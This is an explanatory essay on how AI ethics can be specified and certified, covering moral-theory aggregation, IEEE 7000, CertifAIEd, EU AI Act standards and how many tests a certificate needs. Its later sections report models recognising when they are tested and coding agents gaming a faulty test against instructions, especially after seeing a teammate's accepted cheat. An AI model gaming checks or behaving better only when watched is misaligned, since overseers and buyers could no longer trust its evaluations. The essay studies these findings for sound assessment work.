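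The result can also depend on how a designer describes the outcomes. Suppose the firefighting robot considers both the number of lives and the duty to the collapsed person. Going left always breaks the duty, so its total is zero. If the designer counts lives lost, going right loses four lives when the left room is occupied and none when it is empty. Losing none is better than any outcome of going left, so the argument based on it survives and the robot goes right with a total of 0.5. If the designer counts lives saved, going right always saves one, while going left saves four if the room is occupied. Both arguments for going right then fail, and the doors tie at zero. Under either description, going left saves one more life on average.

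Kolker and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their program. Someone must supply the possible outcomes, and combining incompatible theories can produce the worst features of both. Designers can also place some goods in a higher class than others, so that a tiny chance of a holiday can outweigh a lifetime of free apples.

### Acting without a comparison

The obvious objection to partial rankings is that a machine has to act even when it cannot compare its options. If the robot waits in the hallway because it can't rank the doors, the collapsed person dies, and so may the four people behind the other door. Waiting is therefore a choice with consequences for the people in the building, even if the robot's designers call it abstaining.

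Eckersley lists several possible responses: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the uncompared options as equally good, or do research to settle the question. He admits that none is ideal. A robot in a fire has no time for research, and doing nothing is safe only if nothing bad happens in the meantime.

A machine that treats options it cannot compare as equally good can also lose out over a series of choices. Suppose it prefers plan A to plan A−, a slightly worse version, but cannot compare either with plan B. It could exchange A for B and later B for A−. Each exchange looks acceptable by itself, but the machine ends up with a plan it ranks below the one it started with. It can avoid this by remembering which plans it has given up and refusing anything worse than any of them, but that requires a reliable record of past choices.

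Partial rankings are still useful despite this objection, because they can rule options out. The robot may be unable to compare the two doors but still rank both above staying in the hallway. It can then rule out staying and use a separate rule to choose between the doors, such as a coin toss or a request to the fire commander with a ten-second limit. Hypothetical retrospection includes such a rule, which counts surviving arguments when no action is fully defensible.

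The fallback rule determines what happens in the hardest cases, so it belongs in the specification with the other rules. An evaluator should find out how often the system uses it. If a hospital program refers 60% of its cases to a doctor, a proof that the program obeys its rules does not show whether those patients receive the right treatment.

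## What current AI ethics standards and certificates attest

A hospital that buys a program to help treat patients usually can't inspect its code or find out how thoroughly the developer tested it. The developer knows these things but has little reason to disclose problems. A certificate can help if someone independent checks the program, or its developer, on the hospital's behalf.

A standard is a published set of requirements or procedures for many organisations to follow. Conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. It ranges from reading an application to conducting a thorough audit, in which an assessor examines a system or an organisation's practices and records. A certificate is a formal statement that what the assessor examined meets the requirements.

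### What buyers cannot see

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of qualities that buyers struggle to observe. "Credence attributes" become visible only over many observations. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from one decision whether a hiring program is biased, but a certifier could compare thousands of decisions. Outsiders cannot discover "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the developer tested the system extensively before release, without information from inside the company, however often they use the system.

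If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested system from a careless one, the careful developer gets no reward for the extra cost. A certificate can provide that reward. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and they may arise partly because careful companies are more eager to apply.

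A certificate can be inaccurate, or it can accurately state that a system meets criteria that do little for the goal behind them. To keep certificates accurate, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Such assessments don't fix poorly chosen criteria, such as a rule that requires a particular dataset because it covers many demographic groups. Once a better dataset exists, that rule will hold systems back.

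### IEEE 7000 step by step

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 7000 in September 2021. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of processes for considering ethical values while designing a system. It is also an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how it works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard.

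The organisation first commits time and money to the work and agrees to involve a wide range of stakeholders. A specialist called a Value Lead guides the project. The team describes how people will use the planned system, then puts three questions to stakeholders, one from each of the main ethical theories:

- **Utilitarianism:** Which values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
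- **Virtue ethics:** How would such use affect people's character in the long term?
- **Duty ethics:** Which personal maxims or priorities, important enough to preserve in society, would the system affect?

If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question based on it. The virtue question is about the character of the people the system affects, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can have virtues.

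For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students identified 63 values that the platform could promote and 54 that it could violate. Because these lists can be long, the team groups the values into clusters. Each cluster has a core value, which people usually want for its own sake, and more specific qualities that support or undermine it. When a fashion retailer planned to track older customers' locations inside a shop, for example, the core value of helpfulness included quick access to staff and less time spent searching. The team also adds qualities from law and philosophy, because stakeholders rarely think of everything. Someone worried about privacy may object to the sale of voice recordings without mentioning the other principles in data protection law.

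Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters by their importance to the organisation. They consider seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not use people merely as means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the priorities under their own maxims.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has published.
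5. It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Finally, the team turns each pair of a core value and a quality into an Ethical Value Requirement and records it in a Value Register. For privacy and informed consent, the requirement might be that users can consent easily after receiving information that a layperson understands. The team can add a measurable threshold for testers to check later, such as nine out of ten test users correctly describing what the app records. Some requirements concern the organisation instead of the software, such as having enough staff to respond when someone presses the help button in the shop's app.

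### What the three questions find

Bednar and Spiekermann's *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* tested similar questions on 71 master's students in information systems, many of whom probably also had jobs. Twenty-four assessed a fictitious smart teddy bear, 12 assessed a fictitious bike courier app, and the other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. The students described 1,471 positive and negative effects in total, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues.

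| | Utilitarian question | Virtue question | Duty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideas about values or virtues** | 583 | 386 | 295 |
| **Different values and virtues** | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| **Largest category of ideas** | instrumental values, such as efficiency (47%) | virtues, such as patience (66%) | intrinsic values, such as equality (57%) |

The utilitarian question produced twice as many ideas as the duty question but hardly more variety. The virtue question brought out 44 of the 47 virtues in the study, including some that a product team might easily miss. For example, the constant company of a digital teddy bear might weaken a child's courage. Bednar and Spiekermann conclude that the theories complement each other.

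The answers to all three questions largely missed the same kinds of values. About half the ideas concerned values for individuals, and only 10.5% concerned social values. The only environmental value listed was a greener city if couriers used bikes instead of cars. Nobody listed the electronic waste from a smart teddy bear. The sixth ranking criterion mentions the environment, but the people doing the ranking can only rank values already listed.

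The comparison between theories is also less reliable than the numbers make it look. The duty question always came last, which may be why its answers were fewer and often repeated earlier ones, such as privacy. Because every student used all three theories, the study cannot show how many of these values they would have found by thinking about the product without a theory.

### Who settles the conflicts

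Most of the frameworks discussed so far use an ethical theory to score or rank the available actions, but IEEE 7000 uses it only to help people identify values. A duty that a deontologist considers absolute is listed in the Value Register as one item among many, and its final rank depends on the organisation.

In this process, people rank core values, and the ranking determines which value gives way, though Spiekermann and Winkler write that ranking values avoids treating them as trade-offs. Students who visited the fashion shop and talked to older customers ranked helpfulness first, while students who had first read a list of common values ranked privacy first. Spiekermann and Winkler reply that laws and international agreements would move privacy up, either above helpfulness or at least high enough for the system to comply. On this account, law rather than any of the three theories settles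 the conflict.

The people doing the ranking may also disagree. The rankings of customers, staff and managers could even form a majority cycle, like those of the three theories in the section on voting. Spiekermann and Winkler list criteria for the ranking but give no rule for combining different rankings, so the result may depend on who runs the meeting.

There is a good argument for leaving open how values are ranked, because many of the organisations a standard is meant for would not accept one that imposed a single ethical theory or voting rule. IEEE 7000 also requires a record linking features of the system to the values behind them, so an auditor who disagrees with the ranking can at least find out what it was.

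### IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for individual AI products. According to IEEE, it covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four phases.

In the enquiry phase, the applicant and an IEEE-authorised assessor agree on the product, the scope and practical matters such as the budget. They then agree, in the ethical profiling phase, on which values the product affects and how strongly. This profile determines which detailed criteria apply. During the assessment, the applicant gathers evidence for each criterion while the assessor explains the criteria and comments on the evidence. The applicant then submits a "Case for Ethics", a document that sets out how the product meets the criteria. In the last phase, a certifier independently reviews the document and related material. If the certifier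 accepts the case, the product receives a certificate, the CertifAIEd mark and a place in a registry.

The certifier's review is a safeguard, since the assessor has by then spent a lot of time helping the applicant. But the applicant supplies the evidence, an arrangement Cihon and colleagues warn about. A certifier reading a well-written Case for Ethics may have no way to discover a failed test that the applicant left out. The applicant also influences the profile, and therefore the criteria.

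The criteria can also conflict. To check a lending system for racial bias, a bank may need to collect data on applicants' race, which it would otherwise avoid doing to protect their privacy. Someone then has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better bias test.

Vienna was the first city to earn the IEEE mark. IEEE issues each certificate for the product the assessor examined, so Vienna's mark does not cover every AI system the city uses.

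IEEE tells European customers that the programme assesses "ethics governance" during design and implementation, but elsewhere it says the programme assesses a product's "ethicality". The first description fits the procedure much better, because an applicant can document good governance without showing that the product's decisions are right.

### The European standards

In the European Union, some standards have a legal effect that the IEEE schemes lack. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are turning these requirements into technical specifications called harmonised standards.

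Once the Official Journal of the European Union lists such a standard, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that authorities then presume the system meets the corresponding legal requirements and bear the burden of proving otherwise.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act in place by late October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October.

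EN 18286 applies to the organisation that provides an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and connects it to Article 17 of the AI Act. Each listed standard has an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements, and the presumption of conformity covers only those requirements. Authorities will therefore presume that a hiring-software company that follows EN 18286 has an adequate quality management system, but not that its software is accurate or its training data good enough, because other standards cover those requirements.

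Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is no substitute for the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission points out that the two have different goals and definitions.

Most of the remaining standards are late. They cover topics such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they assigned a small group to finish the six most delayed drafts and decided to skip the final formal vote for any standard whose consultation went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity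 standard.

Partly because of these delays, the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It refers developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

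Working quickly has drawbacks when technical committees make moral choices, such as how much human oversight is enough. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the EU's AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What each scheme examines

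| Scheme | What it examines | How it handles moral conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| **IEEE 7000** | the design process and its records | the organisation ranks the values, within the law |
| **IEEE CertifAIEd** | documents and other evidence about one product | the applicant and assessor agree on the relevant values and criteria |
| **EN 18286** | the provider's quality management system | the law sets the requirements, and the provider manages compliance |

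Another recent European standard concerns people. EN 18274, which appears in a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists.

These schemes consider the system's behaviour only indirectly. A team using IEEE 7000 can set thresholds and test whether the system meets them, and a CertifAIEd applicant can submit test results as evidence. The planned European standards on accuracy and robustness should bring more direct tests, but a system can be accurate and robust while following a moral rule that many people reject.

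None of the three schemes uses a formal model of moral disagreement, such as credences, a bargaining formula or a voting rule. Suppose one manufacturer builds a firefighting robot that goes left, toward the four people who may be behind the closed door, and another builds one that goes right, toward the collapsed person. Both manufacturers could follow IEEE 7000, earn the CertifAIEd mark and comply with EN 18286. A fire department comparing only the certificates would not learn that the robots make opposite choices.

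## What formal results could add to a certificate

Formal methods are most useful for narrow claims, such as which door each robot takes. An assessor could, for instance, certify to the fire department that one version went to the visible victim in every simulated fire of a certain kind.

### What an assessor has to settle first

To certify a claim, an assessor has to settle which system it covers, what requirement the system must meet, how to test it, what result counts as a pass, and under what conditions the result holds.

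A certificate needs to specify more than a product name, because one name can refer to several systems that behave differently. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of this OpenAI system, which shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. An early variant, without the separate programs that screen for dangerous biology, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. An updated variant that OpenAI then supplied refused every request, as did the variants with the full set of safeguards.

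Different people often set the requirement, the test and the pass mark. A law may require hiring software to be fair without explaining how to measure fairness. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) assigns the steps to different groups. Governments set the legal requirement, standards organisations turn it into specific criteria and test procedures, researchers and companies supply the measurements, and auditors certify the result. If a step is missing, two auditors can examine the same software and reach different verdicts.

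The assessor should set the pass mark before testing, because a developer who has seen the results can choose a mark the system meets. The certificate's conditions cover who will use the system, for what purpose, and how long the certificate lasts.

### What each kind of result supports

The frameworks in the earlier sections would support quite different claims.

| Output | What an assessor could certify | What the claim depends on |
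|---|---|---|
| **Game score** | this version cooperated in at least 90% of 1,000 prisoner's dilemmas | the stories, payoffs and opponents |
| **Population forecast** | in this model, people without the system are no worse off when 40% of people have it | how people choose and pay for systems |
| **Weighted ranking** | the robot goes right for any credence in deontology above 1 in 9,001 | each theory's scores and their shared unit |
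| **Bargain** | the chosen plan scores at least as high on every theory as the disagreement point | the choice of disagreement point |
| **Voting principle** | the rule never reverses a unanimous preference | who votes, and on which options |
| **Proof** | the program obeys its specification in every modelled situation | the model, the specification and the accuracy of the inputs |

A mathematician needs to establish the claims about bargaining, voting and proof only once, because they stay true until somebody changes the procedure. A game score is measured on a sample, so it has a margin of error. A population forecast describes a whole society, which no single developer controls, so it would make little sense on a product label, but a regulator might use it to decide which kinds of system to allow.

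The claim about the weighted ranking is more useful than the ranking itself. Two people who give deontology weights of 1% and 40% can see that their disagreement doesn't affect the robot, and can argue about the scores instead.

To conclude from these claims that a system is ethical, an assessor also needs a moral premise, such as that cooperating in these games is right.

### Testing an algorithm with a repeated game

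Wang, Wan and Wang (2018), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, suggested such a test while IEEE was still drafting P7000, the standards series that includes IEEE 7000. They objected that verbal checklists, which they say are widely used in developing the series, lead to arguable results, and proposed a numerical test in the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead.

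They tried it on two simple programs. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round.

| Previous round | "Extortion" | "Generosity" |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 69% | 100% |
| **Only the program cooperated** | 0% | 18% |
| **Only the other player cooperated** | 54% | 100% |
| **Both defected** | 0% | 36% |

With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, these probabilities fix how the two players' long-run average payoffs are related, whatever the other player does. Under Extortion, the program's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the other player's gain. A person who always cooperates with it averages 1.91 per round, while the program averages 3.73. Under Generosity, the other player falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 by a third as much as the program does. Wang and colleagues classify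 Extortion as unethical because it is unfair, and Generosity as ethical because both players can reach 3.

This would make an unusually strong certificate, because an auditor can check the relation with algebra and it holds even against opponents that nobody has tested. Such a certificate is possible only because each program is four fixed numbers. A language model's moves can change with the story and the payoffs, so an auditor who estimated its probabilities in one setting could not assume that they hold in another.

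The moral standard is also open to dispute. Anyone who thinks cheats should not profit could call tit-for-tat a more ethical program than Generosity. Against a player who always defects, Generosity averages about 0.7 per round and the defector about 2.2, whereas tit-for-tat would hold the defector to about 1.

Wang and colleagues also want to take a machine's moral values from experiments with people. In their version of the trust game, player 1 can end the game with $10 for each player or trust player 2. If she trusts him, he either shares, which gives her $15 and him $25, or keeps $40 and leaves her nothing. Of the 46 player 2s who were trusted, 31 shared. From such data, Wang and colleagues calculate that being trustworthy is worth about $7 to player 2 in addition to the money.

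A machine built with that $7 value would betray its partner every time, because sharing would be worth $25 + $7 = $32 to it and keeping everything would be worth $40. The estimate is too low because the calculation treats player 2 as choosing before he knows whether player 1 has trusted him. Once he knows, he needs a value of at least $15 to share. Anyone who puts a number like this into a standard should first check that it reproduces the behaviour it came from.

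### Scores from eleven theories

Another approach has people score something under many ethical theories. Khan and Prithula's *MTEST11* rates policy proposals, rather than AI systems, under eleven theories, including utilitarianism, deontology and environmental ethics. Ratings run from "directly supports" (+3) to "directly against" (−3). The rater first looks for a direct match between the proposal and the theory's norms. If there is none, they consider what the proposal would lead to, and then what it might lead to under certain conditions.

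The published ratings show how hard it is to make such a test repeatable. The report rates the proposal that the AI industry should regulate itself in both a summary table and a table of explanations, and the ratings differ for six of the eleven theories. Deontology, the ethics of care and environmental ethics all change from conditional support to some form of opposition. The average is +0.09 in the first table, which is slight support, and −0.36 in the second, which is slight opposition.

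Wording can also affect the ratings. When several inferences are equally direct, the procedure favours the one that matches the proposal's tone, which gives an advantage to anyone who phrases a proposal positively. Some of the statements aren't proposals. One of them, that regulating AI will stifle innovation, is a prediction about the economy. Deontology receives the rating "directly against" for this statement, but a deontologist could believe it and still want the regulation.

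Khan and Prithula present the method as a way to make moral assumptions explicit, and it makes them explicit enough for a reader to find these problems. It is much less suitable as a pass mark for a certificate.

### What an average hides

Averaging ratings can be misleading even when the ratings are perfectly repeatable. Suppose four panels, each applying one theory, rate two hospital triage programs from 0 to 10.

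| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | 6 | 10 |
| **Deontology** | 6 | 1 |
| **Virtue ethics** | 6 | 5 |
| **Ethics of care** | 6 | 8 |
| **Average** | 6 | 6 |

Program B might save more lives by taking ventilators away from patients who are already using them, and a hospital that saw only the averages would have no reason to check whether it does this.

The average also treats a point from the deontology panel as worth the same as a point from the utilitarian panel, which again raises the problem of a shared unit. Someone who reads the table row by row needs to assume only that each panel used its own scale consistently. But the full set of scores doesn't settle which program the hospital should buy. It would do so only if one program did at least as well as the other in every row and better in some. A third program with a 7 in every row would beat A under any weights,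 but whether it beat B would still depend on the weights.

Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026), in *EEFA*, propose a score for AI agents with practical dimensions in place of theories. Raters use an agent's logs, messages and actions, and ignore what it reports about its own intentions. Each dimension has four or five criteria, scored 0, 1 or 2, which the formula converts to a scale from 0 to 10. The overall score is

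E = 0.25A + 0.25H + 0.20T + 0.15P + 0.15R,

where A is how far the agent leaves people in control, H is avoiding harm, T is honesty, P is privacy and R is whether others can trace what the agent did.

An agent that scores 0 on privacy and 10 on everything else gets 8.5. If an agent's only fault is that it consistently uses personal data for purposes nobody agreed to, it fails one of the four privacy criteria and gets 9.6. A minimum of 5 in each dimension would rule out the first agent but not the second, whose privacy score is 7.5. Some criteria would therefore need their own minimums.

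Pallikala and Hariprasad have not yet tried the score on any agent. In a related audit of existing benchmarks, they plan to have two people score the same material independently. Their target for agreement is a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Khan and Prithula's two sets of ratings for self-regulation have a kappa of only about 0.28.

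### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails 1% of the time. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. An assessor who runs 299 tests without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.01%, the same calculation gives 29,956 tests. The number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

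A failure rate just under 1% may be acceptable for a robot that attends ten fires a year, but a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could fail on almost 10,000 of them.

The confidence level applies to one planned run of tests. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests, but if its developer can try ten times, the chance of passing them all at least once is about 40%. The certificate should therefore list every attempt. An assessor who wants to allow one failure has to plan for 473 tests instead of 299.

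The tests also have to be independent. If an assessor writes ten scenarios and rewords each 30 times, the 300 results may contain little more information than ten. Ten tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Even a large, independent sample covers only the kinds of situation the assessor drew it from. OpenAI wrote in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

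### When the sample no longer matches the use

Suppose a chatbot never gives harmful advice to adults but does so in 30% of conversations with teenagers, who make up 1% of the test conversations. Its overall failure rate is 0.3%, and it has a 41% chance of passing all 299 tests. If a school then buys it for its teenage students, the failure rate there is 30%. The assessor's arithmetic was correct, but it applied to a different group of users. Pallikala and Hariprasad argue for similar reasons that ethical requirements should apply to each deployment as well as to the underlying platform.

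Updates cause a similar problem, because the old results describe the earlier version of the system. The developer would have to repeat the tests or show that the update could not have affected the results. *Towards a Framework for Supporting the Ethical and Regulatory Certification* (Kovac, Neumaier and colleagues, 2025) describes software that stores each version of a system with its data and test results, and continually checks these records against the certification criteria. The project had only prototypes at that stage. Such a tool could alert an assessor that a certificate no longer matches the current version, but somebody would still have to test the new one.

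One advantage of a separate decision program is that a proof about how it chooses between doors still holds if the robot's developer updates only the camera software, although the update may give the program better or worse information.

People who deliberately look for failures are harder to account for, because random tests measure how often a system fails with typical users. If it fails on one prompt in 10,000, someone who tries 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and a determined user will search more cleverly than that. The user can then repeat the prompt or post it online, and the system will fail on that prompt more than 0.01% of the time.

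### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. Newer models do so too. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

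Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and saw little misbehaviour. But the model recognised tests so often that Apollo concluded these low rates "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news site Transformer.

Running more tests is a poor way to correct for a model that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in real use, but recognises 99 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails only 0.05% of tests, so it has an 86% chance of passing all 299. An assessor who ran 30,000 tests would see about 15 failures and estimate a failure rate a hundred times too low. If the model couldn't recognise tests, it would almost certainly fail at least one of the first hundred.

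A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it, but an assessor who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether recognising the test improved it. Checking a random sample of the system's real decisions after release would avoid this problem, provided that the people affected agree and that early mistakes do little damage. The problem also doesn't arise for programs whose rules an assessor can read. Extortion, for example, uses the same four probabilities whether or not it is being tested.

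### Agents that behave differently in groups

An agent can also pass a fair test alone and then behave badly among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty and rejected correct solutions. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

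| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Working alone** | 7% |
| **Shared record contains only honest work** | 4% |
| **Shared record contains a teammate's accepted cheat** | 94% |
| **Shared record contains a cheat after an AI reviewer's check** | 34% |
| **Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheated** | 2% |
| **Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheated** | 44% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents in the fourth row saw a cheat labelled as rejected, and a third of them still cheated. Agents cheated less when the example was labelled as rejected than when it was labelled as accepted, but the rejection didn't cancel the effect of seeing the example.

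A certificate that allowed cheating in up to 10% of cases would pass the agents that worked alone and fail the same agents once they saw an accepted cheat. Small changes in the instructions also mattered. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. The description of the certified system therefore has to include its instructions and what it can read from other agents.

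The results varied by model and situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second warning. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments don't show how often such cheating would start or spread in other settings, such as a hospital.

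An assessor could still use the method, since placing an accepted violation in the shared record takes little effort. The result would support a claim such as "this agent followed the rule in 299 of 299 cases after seeing a teammate break it". Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of its 84 cases, which supports a cheating rate below about 3.5% on these tasks.

### Whether people will read the conditions

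Because the certificate has so many conditions, the main worry is that buyers will notice the mark and skip them. "Passed 299 simulated fires" can easily become "certified ethical" in a brochure. Pallikala and Hariprasad cite an index of 30 AI agents that describes a pattern of "safety washing", in which companies make abstract claims about safety and ethics without the evidence needed to assess the risk. A mark shown without its conditions is such a claim, even if it is based on careful tests.

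Developers could also choose an easy requirement. A robot that always turns right will pass a test that requires it to go to a visible victim on the right, even in fires where everyone would want it to turn left. The buyer or a regulator should therefore choose the requirement, and the assessor should report how the system performs under other moral views.

A certificate for the firefighting robot might read: "Decision program 3.1, with the sensor software listed below, went to the visible victim in all 299 fires drawn at random from the department's simulator. A rule that maximises expected lives saved would have chosen the other door in 112 of them. This certificate lapses when either program changes." A fire chief who disagrees with the robot's priority would learn about it before buying one. People can also misread existing marks, so refusing to issue conditional certificates would not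 protect anyone from a misleading logo.

This argument is strongest for buyers such as fire departments and hospitals, which can assign someone to read the conditions. It is weaker for a toy or a phone app, where the logo may be the only part of the certificate the buyer sees. For those products, a mark should name the tested claim, such as "asks before it deletes files". If the claim is too complicated to fit on the label, it is safer to publish the test results without a mark.
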